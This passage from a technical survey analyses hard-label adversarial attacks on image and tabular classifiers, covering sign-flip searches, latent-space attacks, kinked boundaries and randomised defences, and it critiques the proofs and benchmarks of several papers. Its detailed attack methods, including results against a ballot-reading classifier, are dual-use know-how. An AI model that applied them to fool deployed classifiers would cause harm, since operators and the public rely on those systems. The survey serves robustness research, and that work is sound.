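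The decoder also changes the curvature that affects the attack. In latent space, the Hessian of the margin combines the original Hessian, restricted to the directions the decoder can produce, with a term from the decoder's own curvature. A boundary that is flat in pixel space can therefore appear curved in latent space, much as it does in a ray search. For the same reason, the semicircle guarantees only that the latent distance does not increase. The pixel distance usually falls with it, but not always.

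LGC's advantage over CGBA-H on ResNet-50 depends on which paper's CGBA-H result is used. After 10,000 targeted queries, Khine and colleagues report a median distance of 11.16 for LGC and 50.85 for CGBA-H. But Reza and colleagues had reported a median of 9.47 for CGBA-H on the same architecture, which is better than LGC's. The two papers nearly agree on HopSkipJumpAttack (18.18 and 17.68), so the difference seems specific to how CGBA-H ran in the later test.

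The comparison on a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, is more trustworthy because the two papers' medians for targeted CGBA-H are close (8.46 and 8.84). After 10,000 targeted queries on this network, LGC reached 5.63 and CGBA 8.29. In untargeted attacks, LGC was slightly ahead of CGBA-H after 1,000 queries (8.85 to 9.94), but it ended at 2.88, while CGBA reached 1.40. A restricted search space would explain this pattern, because it helps at first but later keeps the attack away from the nearest points.

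In targeted attacks, if the encoded starting image doesn't belong to the target class, Khine and colleagues adjust its code with up to 50 gradient steps on a classification loss. They don't say which classifier supplies the loss. If it is the model under attack, these runs use more than its labels.

LGC-H, the latent version of CGBA-H, did worse than plain LGC in targeted attacks on the Vision Transformer, with a median of 8.46. In pixel space, Reza and colleagues found that CGBA-H did better than CGBA on the same type of network (8.84 against 10.06). The boundary may be flatter in the latent search plane, but Khine and colleagues did not measure its curvature, and they kept σ at 0.0002 throughout. Their additional tests changed the autoencoder and removed the subtraction of G(z₀), so they give only indirect evidence about curvature.

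The table summarises how each method probes and what it assumes about the boundary.

| Method | Probe step | Sampling space | Assumption about curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | D/d | Full input | The gradient of S changes at a limited rate |
| QEBA, NonLinear-BA, PSBA | Can be up to ρ√(d/k) times the full-space limit, if the subspace is no more curved | Subspace or output of a learned function; PSBA searches for the scale | As for HopSkipJumpAttack |
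| qFool (untargeted), GeoDA | Random vectors; Gaussian in GeoDA | GeoDA: full input or low frequencies | Nearly flat between the current point and the nearest one |
| Tangent Attack | Random vectors around the boundary point | Full input in the comparison above | Flat around the current point |
| SurFree | No probes for a normal | Random directions, usually low-frequency | Flat in the search plane |
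| CGBA | σ = 0.0002 per coefficient; length about 0.011 on CIFAR-10 and 0.019 on ImageNet | Full input on CIFAR-10, low frequencies on ImageNet | Works with any curvature, but best when low |
| CGBA-H | As for CGBA | As for CGBA | High curvature and a narrow adversarial region |
| CDBA | As for CGBA | Low frequencies on ImageNet | A circular arc in the search plane |
| LGC, LGC-H | σ = 0.0002 per latent coordinate; length in pixels depends on the decoder | Latent codes | As for CGBA and CGBA-H, but in latent space |

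## Can an attack search over signs without estimating a gradient?

Many robustness tests limit the largest change to any pixel value, rather than the Euclidean distance. If each value may change by at most ε and the boundary is flat, the best attack changes every value by the full ε, up where the margin function S rises with that value and down where it falls. A white-box attacker can do this in one step with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds ε times the sign of each component of the loss gradient. A hard-label attacker can search for the same signs by trying vectors in which each entry is +1 or −1.

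A sign vector has d entries, each a guess at the sign of one component of the gradient, and one query usually tests many entries together. These signs are different from the ones HopSkipJumpAttack averages, which are the answers to its probes.

### Flipping blocks of signs

*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) looks for the sign vector s with the shortest distance r to the boundary, where r is the change per pixel value at which x₀ + rs first becomes adversarial. It starts with +1 everywhere and flips all the signs, then those in each half of the image, each quarter, and so on. After each flip, it sends one query at the old distance in the new direction. If the label is unchanged, the attack undoes the flip. Otherwise, it keeps the flip and measures the new, shorter distance by binary search. Sign-OPT uses the same one-query test, but only to estimate a gradient.

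Suppose an image has four pixels, and S is −0.6 at the original and has the constant gradient (4, 2, −3, 1). Along (+1, +1, +1, +1), S rises by 4 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 4 per unit of r, so the boundary is at r = 0.15. Flipping the last two signs raises the slope to 4 + 2 + 3 − 1 = 8. A query at r = 0.15 in the new direction therefore returns an adversarial label, and the binary search finds the boundary at r = 0.075. Flipping pixel 3's sign added 6 to the slope, while flipping pixel 4's subtracted 2. When the attack later tests single pixels, it flips pixel 4's sign back, which raises the slope to 10 and reduces the distance to 0.06, the shortest possible.

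If the last component were 3 instead of 1, the slope would be 6 both before and after the flip, and RayS would reject it. Yet flipping pixel 3 alone would double the slope. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, call this gain cancellation. (An earlier version of their paper, with the curvature table discussed above, was called *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*.)

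Chen and Gu prove, without assuming smoothness, that a version of RayS that flips one sign at a time reaches a local optimum if it has enough queries. At a local optimum, no single flip shortens the distance to the boundary. This is also the global optimum if the boundary is flat, because each pixel contributes to the slope separately, but it may not be if the boundary is curved.

With 10,000 queries per image and ε = 0.05, Chen and Gu's RayS attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.8% of 1,000 ImageNet images. HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 19.9%, and Sign-OPT, which was designed for Euclidean distance, on 36.0%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.031, RayS and HopSkipJumpAttack both succeeded on more than 99% of images, but RayS needed fewer queries on average (793 against 1,022).

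### How long is a flip?

RayS has no step size to tune, but each flip is itself a finite step. It moves every value in the block B by 2r, so its Euclidean length is 2r√|B|, where |B| is the number of values in the block. Let s_B be the vector s with every entry outside the block set to zero. Starting from the current boundary point, the flip changes S by

−2r Σ_B sᵢ ∂ᵢS + 2r² s_Bᵀ H s_B,

where ∂ᵢS is component i of the gradient at that point and H is the Hessian somewhere along the step. The linear part decides the outcome if

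|Σ_B sᵢ ∂ᵢS| > r |s_Bᵀ H s_B|.

This is the earlier condition for a probe, with δ = 2r√|B|. The right-hand side is at most rL|B|.

Suppose S in the four-pixel example has a second derivative of −10 in each of the last two pixels, while the boundary point at r = 0.15 and the gradient there stay the same. Flipping both signs now adds 0.6 to S through the linear part and subtracts 0.9 through the second-order part, which gives S = −0.3. RayS therefore rejects the flip, even though S should increase according to the gradient at the boundary point. RayS still accepts flipping pixel 3 alone, because that adds 0.9 and subtracts only 0.45.

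In practice, the sign flips RayS tests are much longer steps than HopSkipJumpAttack's probes. On an ImageNet image at r = 0.05, flipping half the values is a step of length 27, if none of them hits the limits of the pixel range. With 1,000 queries, RayS cannot finish testing blocks of 294 values, and flipping one such block is still a step of 1.7. HopSkipJumpAttack's probe step on ImageNet was about 0.000065 after 1,000 queries.

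If the signs in s match the gradient no better than chance, the linear part is guaranteed to determine the result of a typical half-image flip only when the curvature κ in that direction is below about 0.0002. For the block of 294 values, the limit is about 0.003. Sun's typical estimates for untargeted ImageNet attacks were higher, ranging from 0.012 to 0.10. Those estimates come from planes that the attack selected, and the curvature along a flip may be much lower. Still, smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that flips follow the gradient.

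RayS is less affected by such disagreements than an attack that averages probes, because it keeps a flip only after finding an adversarial image at the old distance or closer. A rejected flip may have had the right gradient signs, but it did not give an adversarial image at the distance tested.

### Comparing two flips without measuring them

RayS uses most of the queries for a successful flip on binary search. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search by flipping two neighbouring blocks separately and querying both candidates at the same distance, starting with the distance recorded for the current direction. If neither candidate is adversarial, ADBA keeps the current direction. If only one is, ADBA accepts it and records the distance at which it succeeded. If both are, ADBA tries other distances by repeated halving until it finds one at which only one candidate is adversarial,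 or until the remaining interval is negligible.

A faster version, ADBA-md, uses the median of the distribution of boundary distances as the shared distance. If the two distances are independent, the median falls between them half the time, so the attack needs two attempts on average. Each attempt takes two queries, which gives the average of four queries that Wang and colleagues report.

ADBA's recorded distance can be much longer than the true one, so it can accept a flip that makes the direction worse. In the flat four-pixel example, suppose ADBA has recorded 0.16 for (+1, +1, +1, +1). It accepts the flip of the last two signs, which reduces the true distance to 0.075, but the record stays at 0.16. It then tries pixels 1 and 2 separately. Flipping pixel 1 fails, but flipping pixel 2 gives a distance of 0.15, which is still below 0.16, so ADBA accepts it and loses everything it had gained.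 Curvature doesn't cause this mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't compare a candidate with the current direction. In their preliminary tests, an extra comparison doubled the number of queries and brought very little improvement.

### Do the flips recover the gradient's signs?

Liu and colleagues try to prove that RayS approaches the vector of signs that FGSM would use. Their Theorem 1 concerns m random sign vectors, each scaled to length 1, and an arbitrary unit vector u, which could be the normalised gradient. It states that at least one of them has a cosine of ζ or more with u, with probability at least 1 − q, if

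m ≥ ln(1/q) · exp(C d ζ²)

for some constant C ≥ 1.

This claim is false for some vectors u. If u has only one non-zero component, its cosine with every sign vector is ±1/√d, so no number of samples can give a cosine above 1/√d. The proof needs a lower bound on the probability that a random vector reaches ζ, but it uses an upper bound.

The statement is more reasonable for a gradient with many components of similar size, but then it mainly shows how inefficient random guessing is. By the normal approximation, reaching a cosine of 0.1 takes about 70 million random vectors on average for CIFAR-10 and more than 10³⁰⁰ for ImageNet, whereas averaging just 100 probes gives a cosine of 0.14 on CIFAR-10. RayS doesn't guess independently, and on a flat boundary its one-pixel version can find every sign with d flips.

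Lemma 1 covers the version that flips blocks. It defines the influence of a block as the sum of the absolute values of its gradient components at the current boundary point. It then states that the influence of the blocks selected at level l of the hierarchy is within η_l, the selection error, of the largest influence of any block. The lemma relies on two assumptions:

- Assumption 1: the loss is continuous and locally smooth, so that a first-order approximation is valid nearby.
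- Assumption 2: flipping block B changes the loss by at most 2R|B|, for some constant R.

Neither assumption limits the length of a step. The proof applies the first-order approximation to a change of 2r in every value of the block and drops the higher-order terms, including the second-order part calculated above. In their defence of Assumption 2, Liu and colleagues set r to 1, the full pixel range, to simplify the notation.

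Assumption 2 is easy to satisfy even for long flips, since any network with bounded slopes meets it if R is large enough. But it limits the size of the change in the loss, not its direction. The lemma also requires Assumption 1 to hold over steps of length 27 or 1.7, and local smoothness does not imply that.

Even on a flat boundary, the lemma does not follow from the proof. Liu and colleagues derive two upper bounds on the change in loss and conclude that the change must grow with the block's influence. Suppose all the current signs are +1. A block with components −3 and 3 has an influence of 6, but flipping it changes nothing. Flipping a block with components −1 and −1, whose influence is only 2, does help. The lemma can hold in such cases only if η_l is allowed to be large.

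Theorem 2 adds up these errors. Let 𝓛 be the loss, G the size of its largest gradient component and ‖∇𝓛‖₁ the sum of the absolute values of all its components. If ŝ is the final sign vector, the theorem states that

sgn(∇𝓛)·ŝ ≥ (‖∇𝓛‖₁ / G)(1 − ϖ), where ϖ = Σ η_l / ‖∇𝓛‖₁.

Dividing the left-hand side by d gives the cosine between the two sign vectors. With no selection errors, the guaranteed cosine is the average size of a gradient component divided by the largest, or about 0.17 on ImageNet if the components are normally distributed. An ImageNet search has 18 levels, so if the error at each level averages 1/18 of ‖∇𝓛‖₁, or 5.6%, ϖ reaches 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Liu and colleagues' third assumption is that the errors are small, but they would be large in blocks with mixed signs.

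The proof also switches from the gradient at successive boundary points in Lemma 1 to the gradient at the original image in Theorem 2. If S is quadratic, the outcome of a flip depends on the gradient halfway between the two images being compared. At that midpoint, the block's pixels have their original values, but all the other pixels are still shifted by r. Using smaller blocks shortens the flip but doesn't move the midpoint closer to the original image. In the curved four-pixel example, the last two components of the gradient add up to −2 at the boundary point and +1 at the original image, so the two gradients lead to opposite decisions.

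The theorems don't establish how many of the gradient's signs flipping recovers, but experiments give better evidence that it recovers some. Liu and colleagues tracked the cosine between the search direction and the gradient's signs on 1,000 ImageNet images, and found that it rose as RayS used more queries.

### A better start and better blocks

Liu and colleagues' DPAttack builds its initial sign vector from the image's frequencies, without querying the classifier. It divides the image into small squares and applies the discrete cosine transform to each, as JPEG compression does. For each frequency, it measures how much the coefficient varies from square to square and draws random noise with the same spread. It then converts the noise back to pixels and keeps only the signs.

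The reasoning is that classifiers tend to be most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in natural images. For brightness, Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 on a Vision Transformer and 0.70 on an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, but only 0.03 on ResNet-50. ResNet-50's correlations for the two colour channels are above 0.9, although it is much less sensitive to colour than to brightness.

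The start still works well on ResNet-50, where the average distance to the boundary is 0.078 per pixel value, compared with 0.518 for RayS. For a block of a given size, the first flips are therefore 6.6 times shorter, which also makes the second-order part smaller relative to the linear part.

DPAttack also chooses its blocks differently from RayS and ADBA, which cut the image into equal parts and can split a patch of matching signs in the starting vector. DPAttack keeps each run of equal signs together and combines runs into larger groups. With squares of 8 × 8 pixels, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 runs, averaging 14 values each.

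To explain the benefit, Liu and colleagues count how many runs overlap each constant-sign patch of the gradient. They find about one run per patch, and compare this with the 16 or 17 successive halvings that an equal division needs to isolate a patch. However, they measured only the largest 2% of gradient components, whose patches in convolutional networks are about one pixel. A single pixel always belongs to exactly one run, so the count doesn't show that the runs match the gradient. A run of 14 values probably contains components of both signs, whose effects can cancel when the attack flips the run.

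A test that swaps the parts separately is more informative. The table gives success rates after 500 queries.

| Start and blocks | Vision Transformer | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All +1, equal blocks | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| DPAttack's start, equal blocks | 77.0% | 37.0% |
| DPAttack's start, pattern-based blocks | 85.5% | 50.5% |

The new start alone helps little at this budget, and it makes the attack worse on the adversarially trained network. Most of the gain comes from using it with blocks that keep its pattern intact.

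The main comparison uses 200 images. The first four result columns in the next table are for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 0.05, and the last two are for adversarially trained WideResNets.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | ImageNet, robust, 1,000 | CIFAR-10, robust, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 70.5% | 89.5% | 44.5% | 20.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
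| DPAttack, best fixed square size | 51.5% | 62.0% | 90.0% | 95.5% | 50.5% | 22.5% |
| DPAttack, size chosen per image | 55.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 48.5% | 21.0% |

DPAttack's advantage is large below 100 queries and small by 1,000. The differences on robust networks are also small, between 0.5 and 6 percentage points. In the same ResNet-50 test, HopSkipJumpAttack's success rate fell from 20.0% to 16.5% when its budget rose from 300 to 400 queries. A larger budget shouldn't make an attack worse, so gaps of three or four points may be due to chance. The fixed square size is the one with the best average result, which slightly favours that version. Choosing the size for each image takes about 15 queries on ordinary models and 25 on robust ones.

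### What would scores add?

*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) describes SignHunter, which makes almost the same sequence of flips but uses the value of the loss. It changes every pixel by ε, then flips the signs of the changes in one block and keeps the flip unless the loss falls. Each flip takes one query and no binary search, because the attacker can compare the losses of two images even when both still have the original label.

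An attack that sees scores can also make smaller sign flips than one that sees only labels. SignHunter changes the values in a block by 2ε from the start. RayS has to work at the boundary. Its average starting distance on ResNet-50 was 0.518, about ten times a typical ε of 0.05, so its first flips are about ten times larger.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly prove that SignHunter does at least as well as FGSM after about 2d queries, if the change in loss accurately reflects the slope. This again requires the linear part of the loss to dominate, now over a step of 2ε√|B|. The proof is simpler than those of Liu and colleagues' theorems because the attacker sees the size of each change in loss. On a linear loss, each block contributes separately, and the final single-pixel flips correct any signs left wrong because pixels' effects cancelled within larger blocks.

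An attack can succeed long before it finds all the correct signs. When Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave FGSM the correct signs for only the largest 30% of gradient components and set the rest at random, it still fooled their networks on about 70% of images. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, SignHunter succeeded on every image after an average of 12 queries, while RayS needed 107 in Chen and Gu's tests. The networks were different, so this is only a rough guide to how many more queries an attack needs when it sees only labels.

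The disadvantage can disappear with many queries. Chen and Gu attacked five defended CIFAR-10 networks, allowing up to 40,000 queries. The table shows how many test images each network still classified correctly at ε = 0.031. PGD is a standard white-box attack, here run for 100 gradient steps.

| Defence | RayS (labels) | SignHunter (scores) | PGD (gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.0% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
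| TRADES | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 42.5% | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| Feature scattering | 44.5% | 67.3% | 70.4% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 46.9% | 73.6% | 75.3% |

RayS was slightly weaker on the first two networks and much stronger on the other three. Chen and Gu suggest that the loss is a poor measure of how close an image is to being misclassified, whereas RayS measures the distance to the boundary directly. Having scores can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since an attacker who has them also knows the label and could run RayS.

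*Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between attacks that use labels and attacks that use scores. The target was a classifier that decides whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled, attacked with ε = 16/255. Its accuracy fell to 49.4% under ADBA and 49.8% under RayS, which use only labels, and to 50.0% under Square Attack, which uses scores. With only two classes, however, results so close to 50% may mean that all three attacks fooled the classifier on one class and failed on the other.

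## What happens when the boundary is not smooth or the answers are random?

The theorems about averaged probes assume that the gradient of S changes at a limited rate and that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. Many classifiers break at least one of these assumptions. ReLU networks have kinks, decision tree scores jump, and some defences randomise the classifier's answers.

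A ReLU network's scores are linear within small regions, so the gradient is constant inside each region and jumps at the kinks where regions meet. The gradient Lipschitz constant L is therefore 0 within a region, but no finite L works across a kink, because the gradient changes by a fixed amount over an arbitrarily short distance. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 2 guarantees a cosine of 1 for probes that stay inside one region, but gives no guarantee for probes that leave it.

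A probe that crosses many kinks still behaves much as it would near a smooth boundary. Suppose that it meets kinks at distances t₁, t₂, … from a boundary point x, and that the slope along the probe's direction u changes by Jᵢ at each. Then

S(x + δu) = δ ∇S(x)·u + Σ Jᵢ(δ − tᵢ),

where the sum covers the kinks closer than δ. If there are ρ evenly spaced kinks per unit of distance and each changes the slope by J, the sum is about ½ρJδ². The product ρJ thus takes the place of the second derivative.

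If the changes in slope at the kinks are as likely to be negative as positive, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the slope for randomly placed kinks is J√(ρδ/3). Halving the probe step reduces this error by only 29%, compared with 50% for a smooth boundary. The error disappears once the probe is too short to reach the nearest kink.

### A corner looks the same at every scale

If the current point lies exactly on a kink in the boundary, shortening the probe doesn't avoid the kink. For example, if S(x, y) = y − |x|, the adversarial region is a wedge with a right angle at its tip. Corners like this arise in targeted attacks even on smooth networks, because the target class must score higher than every other class, and the boundary has a corner where two of those other classes tie.

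From the tip of the wedge, a probe that goes one unit right and 0.1 up returns −1, and so does a probe a millionth as long in the same direction. Shortening this probe corrected its answer for the circular boundary in the earlier example, but it doesn't help here because the wedge has the same shape at every scale around its tip.

A quarter of random directions point into the wedge. The expected estimate points along the middle of the wedge, which is a useful direction for the attack, but it is only 71% as long as it would be on a flat boundary. The attack therefore needs twice as many probes as on a flat boundary for the same accuracy, or 1.5 times as many if it subtracts the mean answer. These figures are the same in any number of dimensions if the boundary bends in only one plane, and they don't depend on δ.

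Corners where many faces meet are worse. If ten perpendicular faces meet at the tip, only one direction in 1,024 is adversarial, and about 91% of batches of 100 probes contain no +1 answer.

An attack will rarely land exactly on a corner, but it may move towards one. If the original input is at (0, −1), directly below the wedge, the tip is the nearest adversarial point, at a distance of 1. HopSkipJumpAttack might reach (0.05, 0.05) on the right-hand face, at a distance of 1.05, and take an update step of half that distance. Very short probes give the exact normal of this face, but a step along it carries the attack across the wedge, and the next binary search ends on the other face at a distance of 1.33. The rule that halves ξ doesn't prevent this, because the step ends at an adversarial point. Probes long enough to detect both faces equally give a direction close to straight up, and the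 same update step then reduces the distance to 1.03.

The more accurate normal therefore gives the worse move. But longer probes help only to a limited extent in high dimensions, because a random probe on a CIFAR-10 image moves only about δ/55 in any one direction. At a distance of 1, HopSkipJumpAttack's usual probes would detect the second face only within about 0.000006 of the corner.

### Attacks on models without useful gradients

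Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJumpAttack against three defences on handwritten digits. Defensive distillation hides the gradient but hardly affected the attack. With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 91% of images at a Euclidean distance of 3.

Region-based classification samples points from a small cube around the input, classifies each one, and returns the majority label. Near the boundary the vote is close, so the same input can get different labels. This made the binary search unstable, and Chen and colleagues had to raise its tolerance to 0.01, over 200 times the 0.000046 that the published rule gives for Euclidean distance on these images. They don't say whether they also lengthened the probes, but the usual probe of D/784 would be much shorter than the offset that a tolerance of 0.01 allows. With 2,000 queries, the attack succeeded on 93% of images at a distance of 3. With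 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it roughly matched a white-box attack designed for randomised defences.

Adversarial training was the only one of the three defenses that was effective against the attack. After 50,000 queries, the attack had succeeded 11% of the time, leaving the network's accuracy at 87.58%.

HopSkipJumpAttack also works on models with no gradient, such as Chen and colleagues' random forest for black-and-white digits. With a cut-off of 0.5, its median distance was 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack's was 5 after 25,000. HopSkipJumpAttack needed 25,000 queries to succeed on 99% of images at a distance of 3. Chen and colleagues point out that "gradient direction" needs a different definition for such a model.

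This forest was harder to attack than the one with a cut-off of 0.1 because its boundary was further away, not because it was rougher. Switching on a black pixel takes a change of 0.5 instead of 0.1. With a total distance of 3, an attacker can switch on 36 black pixels at a cut-off of 0.5, but every pixel in a black image at 0.1. Raising the cut-off also lowered accuracy on unmodified images by 1.5 percentage points.

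### How roughness can look like robustness

Attacks that estimate gradients from scores can fail when the score is not smooth. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on four cybersecurity datasets. The model's score is constant inside each box formed by the trees' thresholds, so a finite difference within a box is zero.

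Their robustness index is the average accuracy as the permitted change in each feature rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations. A higher index means the attack was less successful. ZOO estimates gradients from score differences, while Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that improve the score.

| Dataset | Features | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJumpAttack |
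|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 48 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 network traffic | 42 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT network traffic | 10 | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 encrypted traffic | 83 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

XGBoost seems almost immune on three of the datasets when ZOO is the only attack considered. On the phishing data, increasing ZOO's iterations from 20 to 200 made no difference. Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that ZOO's failure is intrinsic to the piecewise-constant scores, but these tests varied the number of features and iterations, not the length of the finite difference, and a longer difference would cross more thresholds.

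HopSkipJumpAttack avoids this problem because binary search first finds a place where the label changes. Its high index on the HIKARI data probably reflects its small budget of eight rounds of 20 probes more than real robustness. On a flat boundary, 20 probes give a cosine of about 0.75 with 10 features and 0.37 with 83, which fits the attack's better results on NF-ToN-IoT. The comparison is also rough because Rajhans and Khawarev ran each test once, gave the attacks different numbers of queries, and used 120 samples for HopSkipJumpAttack but 300 for the others.

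### PopSkipJump's model of random answers

Random answers can cause errors in the binary search for the boundary. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, a search of 15 queries has a 54% chance of containing at least one error. An early error is especially harmful because the search discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed PopSkipJump for such classifiers. They assume that the probability of an adversarial answer rises along an S-shaped curve as the input crosses the boundary. At a distance y inside the adversarial region (negative on the other side), it is

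p(y) = ε + (1 − 2ε) / (1 + e^(−4y/w)).

Here w is roughly the width of the zone in which the answers are uncertain, and ε is the chance of a wrong answer far from the boundary. An ordinary classifier has w = 0 and ε = 0. In their plots, output probabilities along the search lines had this shape for almost all the images they checked.

PopSkipJump replaces binary search with a Bayesian search. It starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of boundary position, w and ε on a grid. It then queries the point whose answer should provide the most information about these three unknowns, updates their probabilities, and repeats.

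The same estimates determine the number of probes. Let C be the cosine that HopSkipJumpAttack would achieve with its usual batch if the answers were reliable. PopSkipJump uses

n = C²(d − 1) / (α²(1 − C²))

probes, where α is the average of a probe's answer multiplied by its normal component, measured in standard deviations. For reliable answers exactly at the boundary, α is 0.80. Random answers and an inaccurate search both lower α and so raise n. The attack therefore keeps searching only while an extra search query saves at least one probe. It sets the probe step in advance, at √d·D/100, where D is the distance to the original.

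### Why random answers favour longer probes

A random probe moves about b = δ/√d along the normal. If b is much smaller than w, the probe stays where either answer is almost equally likely. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight ramp, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues do to simplify the calculation, gives at the boundary

α = (1 − 2ε) · (2b/w) · P(|Z| < w/(2b)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For short probes the last factor is close to 1, so α is proportional to δ. Halving the probe step then quadruples the number of probes.

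The table applies this formula to a flat boundary on a CIFAR-10 image, with D = 1, w = 0.01 and ε = 0.

| Probe step δ | Probes needed, relative to reliable answers |
|---|---|
| 0.00033 (HopSkipJumpAttack) | 460,000× |
| 0.01 | 490× |
| 0.1 | 4.9× |
| 0.55 (PopSkipJump) | 1.09× |

Curvature still limits the step, but less strictly than when answers are reliable. If the boundary has curvature κ in every direction, a step of δ shifts a probe's distance from it by about κδ²/2. On the ramp, this changes the share of +1 answers but not the signal, as long as the shift is below w/2. The longest useful step is therefore a little less than √(w/κ), if w exceeds 1/(κd). With κ = 1 and w = 0.01, the limit is about 0.1, or 300 times HopSkipJumpAttack's step. For the same reason, it does no harm if the search stops slightly off the boundary, so the search doesn't need to be precise when the zone of uncertain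 answers is wide.

PopSkipJump's step is far longer than this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues chose it after finding that such long steps hardly affected HopSkipJumpAttack on ordinary networks, whose boundaries are probably nearly flat in most directions. They left measuring the curvature to future work.

### What random answers cost the attacker

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the attacks on digits while replacing some labels at random. The table gives median distances relative to PopSkipJump's result when no labels were replaced.

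| Attack | No labels replaced | 5% replaced | 10% replaced | Queries at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopSkipJump | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 17,856 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.02 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 13,333 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, each query sent three times | 0.98 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 42,009 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.77 | 26 | 26 | 27,561 |

With no labels replaced, PopSkipJump used 11% more queries than HopSkipJumpAttack. Replacing 5% or 10% of labels raised PopSkipJump's query count by about a quarter. The formula for α predicts 12% more probes at the 5% rate and 27% more at the 10% rate, because a replaced label on the adversarial side is usually another wrong class and does no harm.

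Sending each query three times helps the binary search but is an inefficient way to estimate the normal. When the answers are close to random, a majority vote of three raises α² by a factor of 2.25, while three probes in new directions have the same effect as raising it by a factor of 3. The length of the probe step mattered more. HopSkipJumpAttack with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump, and it improved greatly when Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave it PopSkipJump's longer step.

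A wide zone of uncertainty increases the number of queries much more than a few replaced labels do. If a classifier draws its label at random from its output probabilities, w can be about as large as D. At PopSkipJump's step, a batch of 100 probes then grows to about 160,000 under the formula. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that an attack may need a million queries at high noise levels. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote, so a million queries would have taken about nine hours.

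### Slowing the attack or moving the boundary

The most likely answer of a random classifier at each input defines an ordinary classifier with a fixed boundary. Randomness that does not move this boundary slows the attack, but the nearest adversarial input is as close as before.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested four sources of randomness on digits and CIFAR-10: drawing labels from the output probabilities, switching off random units (dropout), adding Gaussian noise to the input, and random cropping. After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median distances were about the same as HopSkipJumpAttack's on the networks without randomness. They conclude that such defences add "almost no extra robustness", which is true of distance, although the defences do increase the number of queries the attack needs.

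Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, defend a network by adding noise to its hidden layers. They assume that the average output stays the same, and acknowledge that the original network's adversarial examples therefore still work. But when an attack such as RayS checks whether a new direction reaches the boundary sooner than the best one so far, the noise can reverse the answer if the two distances are close. RayS may then record a distance that is too short and go on to reject better directions.

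*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) are defences against attacks that use the classifier's scores, so they offer at most indirect evidence about hard-label attacks.

*ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting models from being copied, argues that repeating a query can undo any defence that randomises each query separately. Its defence therefore makes the same change every time a given input is sent. This would be less useful against a hard-label attack that averages its probes, because the attack can send slightly different inputs instead of repeating one. If the errors on those inputs are unrelated, they still average out.

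Randomised smoothing, by contrast, can move the boundary. It creates a new classifier by averaging the original's predictions over Gaussian noise added to the input (*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, 2025). Where the boundary is flat, the majority label still changes in the same place, but noise of standard deviation σ moves a curved boundary by about ½σ² times the sum of its principal curvatures, towards the inside of the curve.

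For example, if the adversarial region on CIFAR-10 is the inside of a sphere of radius 10, the curvature is 0.1 in every direction, and noise with σ = 0.05 moves the boundary about 0.38 further from the original. If the boundary curves around the original instead, it moves closer by the same amount. On a saddle whose curvatures cancel, it hardly moves. Smoothing therefore protects best against narrow adversarial regions.

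Smoothing can also certify that no change to the input up to a given Euclidean length alters the smoothed prediction. The certificate holds against every attack, including hard-label ones. *DRIFT* (2025) contrasts such certificates with its own defence, which it supports only with test results. Those results depend on the attack. One of its training variants kept 75.66% accuracy on a ResNet-v2 under an attack that ignored the defence, but all four networks fell below 10% under an attack that took it into account.

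Rajhans and Khawarev's retraining test shows that roughness can be a misleading sign of robustness. They retrained XGBoost on the phishing data with examples from Square Attack. Its index rose from 0.372 to 0.755 under Square Attack but fell from 0.977 to 0.928 under ZOO. Someone who used only ZOO would have concluded that retraining weakened the model.
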